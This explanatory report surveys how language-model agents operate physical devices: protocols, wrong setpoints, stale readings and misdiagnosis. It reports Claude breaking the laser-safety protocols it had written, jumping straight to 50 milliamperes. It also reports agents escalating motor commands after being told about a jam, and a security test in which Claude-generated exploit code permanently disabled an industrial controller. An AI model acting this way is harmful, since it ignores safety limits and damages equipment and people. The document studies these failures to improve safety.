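# Safety of language-model agents that operate physical devices: wrong settings, misread state, limits and human confirmation

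## How a language-model agent operates a machine

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it a list of functions, runs the ones it picks, returns the results and lets it pick again until it has met the user's request. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026), in *Lightfall*, define the term similarly for a control platform they built for X-ray experiments. If the functions search the web or fill in a spreadsheet, their effects stay inside computers. Engineers have also connected agents to pumps, heaters, microscopes and robot arms through the device API, the programming interface that software uses to read a machine's state and change its settings. The agent's choices then lead to actuation, which means that something heats, moves, doses or switches. A wrong number can spoil material, break equipment or injure someone.

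An agent's safety depends on more than its model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents that act outside the chat window, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat every result as the product of a model, a harness, an environment and whoever delegated the authority to act. The harness is the program around the model that assembles the model's input text, handles credentials and passes on the model's calls. The same model can therefore be harmless with one harness and dangerous with another.

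The running example is an invented set-up with a heated vessel of ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C. The heater accepts any setpoint (the target value that a controller must reach and hold) from 0 to 200 °C. That range is the machine limit, which is what the device itself can withstand. The process limit is the narrower range that is safe for the current material, task and surroundings, and here it ends at 70 °C. At full power, the heater warms the contents by 0.5 °C per second. A feed pump delivers 0 to 50 mL of liquid per minute. A chemist asks the agent to bring the vessel to 65 °C.

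### One command, from reading to heat

The agent first takes a reading by calling a function such as `read_temperature`, which might return 20 °C. That figure is one sensor's measurement at one moment. The agent can't tell from it which liquid is in the vessel, whether the stirrer is running, or whether someone turned a valve by hand a minute ago.

The model then reasons over its context, which is the text that the harness has supplied: the chemist's request, descriptions of the available functions, the reading, and as much of the earlier conversation as the harness kept. The model very probably learned the boiling point of ethanol in training, but it cannot tell that this vessel contains ethanol unless the context includes that fact. Real harnesses trim the context heavily. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes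 a system at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Each of the system's six model jobs receives a compact record with the current control values and the last ten events, each cut to a few hundred characters. If the record omits a constraint, the model cannot use it in later decisions unless someone supplies it again.

The agent then makes a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given parameters. For the vessel, the call might be `set_temperature` with `celsius: 65`. Software can check the call against a schema, a formal description of the parameters the function accepts, to confirm that 65 is a number and that no required field is missing. A call for 90 °C would also pass these checks. Zhu and Cai note more generally that arguments can be valid but still wrong in meaning.

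A driver turns the general command into the signals that a particular device understands. The command often passes through several layers of software. At the Advanced Photon Source, a write can travel from the harness to a tool server, then to a queue server that runs operations one at a time, and then through the facility's control network to a motor's firmware. Du and colleagues describe two gaps in the protection provided by the tool server, which is named BAIT MCP. The queue refuses a write that arrives during a scan, but it controls only the operations that pass through it, so it cannot block an operator from moving a motor by hand or a second program from writing to the same network. BAIT MCP also has no approval step, because its developers assign approval to the harness. If the harness has no approval step either, it will move hardware without anyone reviewing the command.

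The controller acts on the new setpoint without involving the language model. It repeatedly compares the sensor reading with the target and adjusts the heater's power. Heating from 20 to 65 °C takes at least 90 seconds. The controller would also reject a setpoint of 250 °C, which is outside the machine limit, whether it came from an agent, a script or a chemist. On the Lightfall platform, Pandolfi and colleagues rely on controllers and independent hardware systems to protect against damage and injury, and they explicitly place the agent and its tools outside that safety envelope. But the vessel's controller would accept 90 °C, because that is within its limits of 0 to 200 °C and it has no record of what the vessel holds.

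Finally, the model receives a result. This may be "success" within a fraction of a second, while the ethanol is still at 20 °C, because the function finishes once the controller has the new setpoint. Only another temperature reading can show whether the liquid has reached that setpoint. For operations that last minutes or hours, Du and colleagues recommend an interim reply that gives a job number and says the work is still running. They also warn that a request may have reached the device even if no reply comes back.

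On 19 May 2026, Pandolfi and colleagues recorded an agent running a scan on real hardware at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley. A scientist typed a request to scan one detector signal while two motors each moved over a range from 0 to 5. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found a service that plans adaptive measurements, sent it the experiment design and launched a scan procedure already registered in the system. After ten quasi-random points, a statistical model chose where to measure next. The language model set the scan and its bounds, and conventional software worked out the individual movements. Du and colleagues recommend this division of labour. They prefer giving an agent one function that acquires an image to giving it separate functions for the motor, shutter and detector, because a long chain of low-level calls makes the agent's behaviour less predictable.

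### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting a model to a device used to require custom code for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides a common format. A server, typically a small program with access to the device, publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The model selects a tool, a client inside the harness sends the call, and the server returns a result with a flag for errors. In December 2025, when Anthropic donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion for its main kits.

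The protocol version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one request to the next. This is mostly a convenience for web services, but for the vessel it means the protocol does not link the "65 °C" command to the 20 °C reading that prompted it, unless the tool's developer added a parameter to do so.

The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a call, which in documents of this kind is a recommendation, not a requirement. Servers are required to validate all inputs, but the people who build each server decide what counts as a valid temperature. The same version of the specification lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. Zhu and Cai conclude that the protocol makes tools interoperable but does not establish that a tool is safe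 or that its server deserves trust.

### The Model Hardware Standard

MCP does not distinguish a physical device, such as a heater, from software, such as a calendar. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is designed for physical devices. Its development began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. The core of MHS is a standard driver with simple commands, chiefly "read" (for example, get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The driver also makes each device discoverable in a common format, so an agent can find and use an instrument that nobody has integrated for it beforehand.

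Much of what an operator needs to know about a machine is not in its code. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely but is usually written in a paper manual or known only to someone who works with it. MHS lets users add such facts to the driver as plain-language tags, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

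The safety of the ethanol vessel would depend heavily on that file. If the laboratory tags the heater as "0 to 200 °C" and leaves out the ethanol, the file describes the heater accurately but gives no safe temperature limit for the process. Zhu and Cai make the general objection that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee complete tags. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how a sentence in a tag becomes a limit that software enforces. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from an Amazon Web Services team that takes part in the preview, adds that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops and that agents work within these "by default", but it does not specify who may change the default.

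An agent can reach an MHS driver through MCP, a command line or code files. In the Fortune article *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, Forlini (2026) reports that MHS is built on MCP, but Anthropic presents MCP as one of the three routes. Code files arguably matter most for safety, because they let an agent chain many commands into a script that runs faster than the model could reason. In Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the effect through a camera, repeated this until it had worked out the alignment, and wrote a script that now aligns the laser in a single command. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the Italian consultancy noze, reports that in every pilot, including one at the quantum-computing company QuEra, the agent likewise writes a fixed script and then takes no further part. People can read and test such a script before it runs, but no model evaluates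 each step while it is running.

Little of the standard was public when the preview opened. On 29 August 2026, noze found no published specification, official code repository, conformance tests or written security model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details on authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation or audit logs. Users had to apply for access. Anthropic promised to release the standard as open source after the preview, along with findings on safe deployment, but gave no date. These accounts all date from the last days of August, so they don't cover the months since.

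### Where agents operate devices

Laboratories adopted these agents early. In April 2023, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. The agent got the name of a heating module wrong, looked it up in the documentation, corrected the program and ran two kinds of coupling reaction. Chemical analysis confirmed the products. By August 2026 the MHS partners were using agents to coordinate several instruments at once. Carnegie Mellon University had an agent run a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces, and reported dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. At the University of Washington an agent monitored a DNA-copying reaction and stopped it at the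 right moment.

The most detailed engineering accounts come from synchrotrons, accelerators that supply X-rays to experimental stations called beamlines. *EAA* (2026) gives agents that can interpret images a set of tools for sample motors, optics, shutters and detectors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, with more than 50 active hours in total, in which one scientist gave high-level guidance to a team of agents. One agent handled the beamline hardware, another analyzed the data, and a third guided the choice of measurement points. Established scientific software carried out the underlying operations. An assistant under development at the Advanced Photon Source has much less authority. It only drafts commands, which the user reviews before anything runs.

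For robot arms, the Strands software starts a simulated arm by default and drives the physical one when the programmer changes a single argument to "real". There is less evidence from industry, and it consists mostly of trials and plans. Doosan Robotics is testing MHS on its arms for automated quality checks, Universal Robots plans to support it, and Danaher is exploring uses with Anthropic. Simpler agents are used in homes, where voice assistants built on language models control lights and thermostats.

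### Why physical errors are different

Programmers can usually rehearse a change on a copy and restore an earlier version if it fails, although some software errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, can be final. Zhu and Cai observe that the physical world, where materials spill, wear and react, has no general equivalent of restoring a snapshot. If the agent sets the vessel to 90 °C and corrects the setpoint once the ethanol is boiling, the correction does not bring back the flammable vapour that has already left the vessel.

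Resending a command is a standard remedy for a lost connection, but it can be dangerous when it makes the machine repeat an action. If an agent resends a command to pump 50 mL because it received no reply, the vessel may receive 100 mL. Resending a setpoint of 65 °C, by contrast, does no harm.

A physical process continues while the model composes its reply or a person reads a request for approval, whereas a program waiting for a model's answer normally stays as it was. At full power, the ethanol goes from 70 to 78 °C in 16 seconds, and a pump running at its maximum adds 50 mL in a minute.

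The agent can also observe only part of the machine's state, whereas a database can report its full contents. The vessel's thermometer measures the temperature at only one point and may have drifted out of calibration, and the vessel may have no sensor for the liquid level, the vapour or a hand near the heater. An agent can also misread what the instruments report. Researchers at Genentech, for example, had to tell Claude that foam in their protein samples, not a software bug, was causing the errors.

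## How a wrong setting reaches a machine

Most wrong settings are numbers that the device accepts. The table lists seven kinds, each with an invented command to the ethanol vessel.

| Kind of wrong setting | Example at the vessel | Does the device accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the machine limit | The agent sends 250 °C. | No, the heater's range ends at 200 °C |
| Wrong unit | The chemist means 72 °F, about 22 °C. The agent sends 72 °C. | Yes, although it breaks the 70 °C process limit |
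| Misplaced decimal | The recipe has a feed of 2.5 mL per minute. The agent sends 25. | Yes |
| Too fast a change | The recipe has one degree per minute up to 65 °C. The agent sends 65 °C at once, and the heater gets there in about 90 seconds. | Yes |
| Right value, wrong device | 65 °C goes to the neighbouring heater, which holds diethyl ether (boiling point about 35 °C). | Yes |
| Safe singly, unsafe together | 65 °C is fine and so is a feed of 50 mL per minute, but the feed reacts with the contents, and the heat carries them past 70 °C. | Yes, both |
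| Small changes that add up | The agent pumps in 50 mL four times. The vessel has room for 150 mL. | Yes, every time |

A range check can pass a value that the device does not accept. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemistry experiments on real equipment. One run requested an acquisition time of 1.64 from a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument that accepts only 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 or 6.4. A check that the value was between 0.4 and 6.4 would have passed it. The instrument rejected the value, and the run produced no valid measurement. A monitoring process had meanwhile queued a second run with the same value, so the agent stopped the whole campaign to save instrument time.

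Wrong combinations of settings are harder to catch because each setting is acceptable on its own. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) reports that eight pipette channels, lowered together, hit the walls of a liquid trough. The agent avoided this by mixing with seven channels and sampling with four at a time. Two robot arms can also collide even when each follows a path that would be safe if the other stood still. In *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark of language models in physical tasks, GPT-6 failed mainly at avoiding such collisions, while Claude Opus 5 more often got the coordination or the order of the steps wrong.

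A setting can also change too slowly. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a microscope that images single atoms with a very fine metal tip. One procedure reshapes the tip by punching it repeatedly into the sample. The agent moved gradually to the punching amplitude, which made each punch last far longer than planned, and the operator had to correct the agent.

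### Inside the machine limit

A setpoint of 120 °C is ordinary for a reaction in a high-boiling solvent, so the heater accepts it. At full power, the ethanol goes from 20 °C to its boiling point in just under two minutes. In an open vessel it then stays at about 78 °C, because the extra heat vaporises the liquid. The controller still reads 42 °C below its target, so it keeps the heater at full power until the liquid has boiled away. In a sealed vessel, the pressure climbs. The heater would have rejected a setpoint of 250 °C, a much larger error, and heated nothing. The machine's limit blocks the most extreme settings but lets through plausible ones, which a person skimming a log is also least likely to question.

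In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist describes connecting Claude Opus 4.5 to a bench power supply and a cheap laser diode that came without a data sheet. The tool's description allowed currents from 0 to 5 amperes, the full range of the supply. But the diode's light output fell off above roughly 0.03 amperes, so the upper limit was more than 160 times the highest useful current. In one run Claude raised the current setting to 2.2 amperes while the voltage was set to zero. In another it raised the setting to 5 amperes, and the light output hardly changed. The physicist reports no damage, probably because the current setting on a bench supply is only an upper limit, and the actual current depends on the voltage. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a system, PhysKit, whose users avoid such wide ranges by setting limits at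 levels the hardware can sustain, below its absolute maximum.

### Where the values come from

A model asked for a complete command will usually produce one, even if its context lacks some of the values. Nobody had told Claude what voltage the diode needed. In one run it chose 3 volts, which was too low, and then increased the current for 50 steps without working out why the light stayed the same. In a second run it chose 5 volts and measured the diode well. In a third it started at 5 volts but raised the voltage to 8 and then 12 during the measurement, which spoiled the data. PhysKit rejects any proposal that omits a required setting, whereas other software might fill in a default.

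Supplying the missing facts helps if they are numbers. The physicist also asked Claude to estimate the current at which the diode starts to lase (the threshold) without letting the diode lase. Warnings about eye hazards and instructions in capital letters did not work. Claude wrote sensible protocols and then broke them, in one case by going to 50 milliamperes in the first step. The only run that properly succeeded had a prompt that gave the operating voltage, the typical threshold range and a light level at which to stop. Another prompt also gave the voltage and the stopping level, but Claude committed three violations in one run. Most prompts were run only once, and the model dates from late 2025, so these results are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often current models fail.

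A setting can be wrong because it was meant for a different machine. If an agent reads the manual of a similar pump that counts in tenths of a millilitre, it will send 25 for 2.5 mL per minute. A pump that counts in whole millilitres will then deliver ten times too much, an error that also occurs with hospital infusion pumps. *Plugging Things In to See What Happens* (2026), a blog post about using a coding agent on household gadgets, describes losing about 90 minutes to firmware for the wrong e-reader. The author had confused two models that had the same processor on different boards, and the agent did not notice. An agent's own notes carry the same risk. In the microscope experiments, the agent stored a sequence of motor moves with a warning that it was safe on the current sample but dangerous on another. Without the warning, the agent could have repeated the moves on the wrong sample in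 a later experiment.

Retries are another source of wrong settings. In the X-ray system *EAA*, an out-of-range value raises an error, and the agent revises its call. This works well for slips like typos. But if the error message gives only the machine limit, an agent that has just tried 250 °C may settle on 200 °C, which the heater will accept even if it is still wrong. With the foaming protein samples at Genentech, according to noze, Claude first retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred up more bubbles. After staff explained the problem, it moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* attributes such limitations to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images, and concludes that its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

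Cheng and colleagues saw an agent respond to failed moves by commanding longer ones. The motor that moves the microscope's tip across the sample had jammed, but nobody had told the agent, which guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue. Even after the operator had explained the jam and raised the drive voltage, the agent sent three commands of 2,000 steps each, which together moved the tip about 6.5 nanometres. If the motor comes free during such a command, it could move the tip much further than anyone intends. When Claude Opus 5 was told about the jam at the start, it took 200 to 500 steps at a time and checked after each move. With the same prompt, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly sent 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

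### AutoLabs and errors in computed quantities

Arithmetic is the source with the most careful measurements. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, tested agents that turn a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They set five tasks:

- eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol
- a set of battery electrolytes with three salts, heated to 40 °C
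- a synthesis on one plate of vials, heated to 60 °C overnight
- a synthesis at 80 °C whose products the robot dilutes and moves to a second plate
- a timed version of that synthesis with six reaction times from 15 to 150 minutes

The team compared 20 set-ups, running each one ten times. Some used a single agent, and others used a supervisor with specialised sub-agents. The set-ups also differed in whether they included calculation tools and self-checks. The models were GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, and o3-mini, which does. Whenever an agent asked a question, the test software replied "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

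The F1 score combines the share of the agent's steps that belong in the expert's procedure with the share of the expert's steps that the agent included, and 1 is perfect. The normalised error is the root mean square difference between the agent's amount and the correct amount, taken over every chemical in every vial and divided by the range of the correct amounts. If the correct amounts run from 0 to 500 µL, an error of 0.25 corresponds to about 125 µL and an error of 0.03 to 15 µL. Because the error is an average, it can be low even when one vial is badly wrong. If one amount in a hundred is off by 150 µL and the rest are exact, the error is also 0.03.

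All the set-ups succeeded on the calibration samples. For the electrolytes, the request said that the robot would dispense ethylene carbonate as a 1% solution, but the models without reasoning treated the solution as the pure chemical. A vial of 500 µL at 0.2% needs 1 µL of ethylene carbonate, which means 100 µL of the solution. Dispensing 1 µL of the solution gives a hundredth of the intended dose, and no volume limit on the robot would block it. Reasoning models interpreted the request correctly, and the error on this task fell by 82% for single agents and 89% for teams of agents. Over the four harder tasks, it fell by 75% and 83%.

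Calculation tools were not always reliable. For a 28% ammonia solution, the agent passed "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" to a function written to prevent mistakes, and the function returned the wrong concentration. Tools helped on the two 80 °C syntheses, where one function closely fitted the problem.

The agents also had to set temperatures, delays and stirring speeds, some of which the team had deliberately left out of the request. The agents omitted a required cooling step to 25 °C about half the time when the request did not mention it, and almost never when it did. If the request called for shaking without giving a speed, they usually included the step, but often at a different speed from the expert's. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute part of this to prompts that did not give suitable ranges for the robot. Panapitiya also says in *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) that a model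 tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grows, which is why the team divided the work among sub-agents.

Self-checking took two forms. In guided checks, a model checked the procedure for one type of mistake at a time, such as inconsistent units, missing delays or the wrong plate, which improved the steps. In unguided checks, a model reviewed everything at once, up to five times, which cut the error in amounts by 37% for the single agent without reasoning and by more than half for the others. The comparison is confounded because the unguided checker was itself a reasoning model. The unguided checker also added unnecessary steps for water. The best set-up, a team of reasoning agents with tools and guided checks, reduced the normalised error to about 0.03.

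One engineer who knew the robot well answered the agents' questions and improved most results, but still missed absent stirring commands, a stirring rate of zero, and caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates. When three data scientists and software engineers without chemistry expertise answered the questions, the procedures for simple and moderate tasks were less accurate than with the automatic "best judgment" reply.

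There is less physical evidence than the number of runs suggests. The procedures made with the engineer's help all loaded into the robot's software and passed a simulation in which the arms did not move. Only the procedures for the calibration samples and the electrolytes ran on the robot itself, and none of them went above 40 °C. The scores compare written procedures with an expert's version, and the team calls the work a case study of one system. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so a current agent would probably make fewer errors. The agents' compliance with the instrument's limits depended on sentences in the prompt, which Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge cannot guarantee it. Fixed rules then translated the steps into machine instructions, and a person reviewed them before a run.

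### An extreme setpoint at Oldsmar

Control software accepted dangerous settings before language models could send them. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw someone with remote access raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls the water's acidity, from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million (KPBS, 2021). The operator reversed the change immediately (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, said that alarms on the water's acidity would have alerted staff in time anyway (ASCE, *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021).

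The Oldsmar incident may not have involved a hacker, although the sheriff blamed one and officials in Washington cited the case for years. In March 2023 Braithwaite called it a "nonevent" and possibly a mistake by the employee who had caught it, the radio station WUSF (2023) reported. The FBI was more cautious in its statement in CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, saying it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Water-ISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, had suggested early on that someone meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 but left the two old zeros in place. This would have produced 11,000 or 11,100, and both figures appear in press reports. Whether the cause was an intruder or a typing error, the interface accepted a value about 110 times the normal one.

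### Damage on record

Few public cases document a language-model agent damaging real equipment, and the clearest one did not involve a wrong setpoint. In a security test reported in September 2026, researchers at Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to a related model. The attack worked after much human guidance, but an attempt to extend it disabled the controller. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) describes the damage as permanent and accidental, and attributes it to code the AI generated. The researchers were deliberately attacking the device, so the case is weak evidence about agents doing routine work. *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, classes the case as a hazard on the ground that no actual harm had occurred, so a count of only the incidents in that database would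 omit it.

The better-known agent accidents involve data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts the loss of two and a half years of records, which Amazon's support staff helped restore within about a day. In laboratories, the published failures mostly wasted time and samples. Cheng and colleagues report no damage by an agent, and the operator caused the one bent tip in their study as a test.

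This short record is weak evidence of safety. Most of these agents worked under close supervision, and a laboratory that breaks a pump has little reason to publish that. Tests don't provide the missing evidence either. According to *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents for processing X-ray data, none of the agent benchmarks it reviews grades a run by its physical consequences. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) uses virtual instruments. It leaves out temperature ramps in cryostats, the chambers that keep samples extremely cold, because such high-risk operations would need interlocks that its system lacks.

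## Acting on a wrong picture of the machine

A command can suit the machine as the agent imagines it and still harm the real one. "Pump in 20 mL" is a sensible command if the vessel has room for 50 mL. If a colleague topped it up by hand five minutes ago, the same command makes it overflow. A check on the number would find nothing wrong, because 20 mL fits both the pump and the recipe. An agent can misjudge a machine in five ways:

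- Stale state: the reading was right when the sensor took it, but the machine has changed since.
- Misread instrument or image: the information is current, but the agent interprets it wrongly, for example by taking 6.5 on a display for 65.
- Hidden state: no reading covers the fact that matters, such as a heater in manual mode, a second user or a missing stirrer.
- Wrong diagnosis: the agent notices a fault but blames the wrong cause.
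- False success: the agent believes that a command took effect when it did not.

### Stale readings and their arithmetic

Suppose the ethanol vessel's heater has no controller, so the agent switches it on and off itself. The heater is at full power, warming the vessel by 0.5 °C per second, when the agent reads 60 °C. The target is 65 °C, so the agent correctly calculates that the vessel needs ten more seconds of heat. But the agent takes 20 seconds to decide, and the heater runs the whole time. When the command arrives, the vessel is already at 70 °C, the process limit. Ten more seconds bring it to 75 °C, three degrees below ethanol's boiling point.

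The error from delay is at most the maximum rate of change times the delay, here 0.5 × 20 = 10 °C. The delay starts when the sensor measures and ends when the hardware responds, so it includes any time the reading or command spends in a queue or waiting for a person's approval. If the thermometer can also be wrong by 1 °C, the total error can reach 11 °C. For the feed pump at full speed, a 20-second delay causes an error of up to 17 mL.

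Language models are slow by the standards of machine control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives rough response times from the logs of Anthropic's robotics tests. The last column shows how much the heater could warm a liquid in that time.

| Model's turn | Typical time | Possible warming |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no reasoning | 2–8 seconds | 1–4 °C |
| One or two images, no reasoning | 5–15 seconds | 2.5–7.5 °C |
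| High reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15–60 seconds | 7.5–30 °C |
| Slowest turns at high reasoning | 60–180 seconds | 30–90 °C |

The bound holds only if the rate is the true maximum. If the feed reacts with the contents, the vessel can warm faster than it would from the heater alone. The bound is also useless for anything that switches between states, like a valve or a door, because a reading one second old can be completely wrong.

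Some commands are still correct after the machine's state has changed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer screens, calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen present when the action is carried out. By that definition, "heat for ten more seconds" becomes stale if the temperature rises from 60 to 70 °C before the command runs, but "switch the heater off" does not.

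Many tests hide the problem because the simulator pauses while the model chooses an action. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, argue that this overrates slow planners, so after each decision they advance the simulation by however long the model took. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) raises the same objection to tests on paused video games. In a game that keeps running, Mario can walk into an enemy before the model decides whether to jump.

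Conventional laboratory software can also act on outdated information. According to Agilent's *Assay development guidelines*, one mixing calculation uses a well's starting volume even if the robot has already drawn liquid from the well. The mixing volume can then exceed what remains, and mixing can introduce bubbles.

### Anthropic's robotics tests

Berman and colleagues tested how well twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and several generations of Claude, turn images and sensor readings into movement. In simulation, the models controlled a humanoid (the Unitree G1), a four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2), a Franka Panda arm in a kitchen, and simple systems such as a pendulum. The team also used a real Go2.

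The model worked at four levels of control. At the lowest, it chose each motor force or hand movement itself. It could also write a Python program to do the controlling, or train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its score by trial and error. At the highest level, it supervised a controller that was already trained, for instance by setting walking and turning speeds.

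The level of control mattered about as much as the model. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The best models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. When models moved the arm directly, the most successful, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, and many completed none. Success rose sharply when a trained controller proposed the arm's movements and the language model could accept, edit or replace them. Every model still did worse on the standard tasks than the controller alone. Mythos Preview, for example, often overrode proposals that would have worked. On three new tasks that the controller could not do, older Claude models kept accepting its proposals about as often as before.

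In the tests of direct control of legged robots, the simulator paused between the model's turns. Real-time control would need about 83 commands per second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The test scores therefore show what the models could do if they were much faster.

The navigation tests give the best evidence on spatial understanding. The models steered the simulated Go2 through eleven tasks, such as finding a table or crossing a maze, and the best average score was 54 out of 100. Adding the robot's heading in degrees to the text improved scores in every set-up tested. A colour overlay showing depth made little difference overall and slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. For the arm, a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the camera image raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Berman and colleagues conclude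 that the main difficulty in navigation is keeping track of where the robot is. This suggests that agents operating other devices should be given a measured position or angle where one exists, instead of having to judge it from a picture.

Runs on the real Go2 were few and informal, but they show how misreading an image can cause a collision. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a crosshair drawn on its camera view. A small trash can appeared left of the crosshair, and the model treated the way as clear, although the can was directly in front of the robot. The robot caught a leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres before the team stopped the run. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the target table's reflection in a glass door, and the team stopped the robot before it hit the glass.

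More reasoning made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse. The clearest exception was Mythos Preview, whose navigation score ranged from 40 with little reasoning to 54 with the most. If the machine keeps moving, an agent that reasons longer also acts on older information. All these scores will soon be out of date, since the overall score more than tripled between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview.

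### Hidden state

A device reports only what its makers built it to measure. A heater switched to manual at its front panel may still accept a setpoint through the device API and then ignore it. The most dangerous hidden fault at the ethanol vessel might be a thermometer that has slipped out of the liquid and is measuring the air, at 20 °C. A controller set to 65 °C then heats at full power because every reading, however often it is taken, indicates that the ethanol is still cold.

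An agent's picture of a machine is often wrong because a person has changed something. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, lists loading mistakes and changes in run order as likely reasons for a normally reliable protocol to fail. The company has demonstrated automatic recovery from such errors through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), but a vendor's demonstration gives little idea of how often recovery succeeds.

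When separate programs control the same instrument, one program may also not register changes made by another. A microscope at the Janelia Research Campus needed seven vendors' programs, launched in a fixed order. As noze describes, MHS replaced this arrangement with a single record of the instrument's state in shared memory, which any connected program can read. An agent can then see when another program has changed a setting, but it still can't detect that someone has swapped a lens by hand. If a program crashes, its last entry may also stay in the record and look current.

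Hidden conditions can spoil an experiment even when every device works. Tetsuwan Scientific, another MHS partner, measured 9,143 pipetted doses to improve its software's model of pipetting. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on the MHS pilots, reports that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. An agent that attributed this variation to pipetting would have adjusted the wrong settings.

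### The foam at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate the BCA assay, a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample. Claude coordinated a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader, which measures the samples optically. It had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin, trying to match as closely as possible a transfer that an expert had made on the same plate.

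According to noze, Claude settled on flow rates of about 140 µL per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts found both values reasonable. The remaining error was about eleven times larger for the protein than for water. Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude mistook errors caused by foam for software failures, so it retried in the same well and made more foam. Viscous solutions foam easily, and foam changes the volume that the pipette draws up, interferes with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distorts the optical measurement. The same foam can therefore spoil both a transfer and the measurement that would check it.

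After the researchers explained the cause and the remedy, which was to use a clean well and mix less, the lesson was added to reusable instructions for handling liquids, so a later run does not have to rely on someone remembering it. Those instructions cover bubbles, though, and would not help with the next unfamiliar fault.

Error codes make such mistakes easy because they usually describe a symptom rather than its cause. On one type of Tecan pipetting robot, the software reports "Clot detected" when the height at which the tip leaves the liquid differs from the height it calculated. Tecan lists three usual causes: a clogged tip, foam or bubbles, and a wrong description of the container in the software. An agent that treats the error as a software problem would be right only in the last case. To tell the causes apart, it needs more evidence, such as a camera image of the well or one attempt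 in a clean well.

Other pilots had similar trouble with diagnosis. At QuEra, Claude could not diagnose a failure in the laser's physical hardware. In the microscope experiments described earlier, an agent concluded that the tip had moved off the crystal when in fact a motor had jammed. These single cases show that misdiagnosis happens, but not how often. The mistake at Genentech wasted some time and material, but at the ethanol vessel a retry with more heat could boil the contents over. A software cap on retries would limit the harm even if the agent never found the cause.

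### Believing that a command worked

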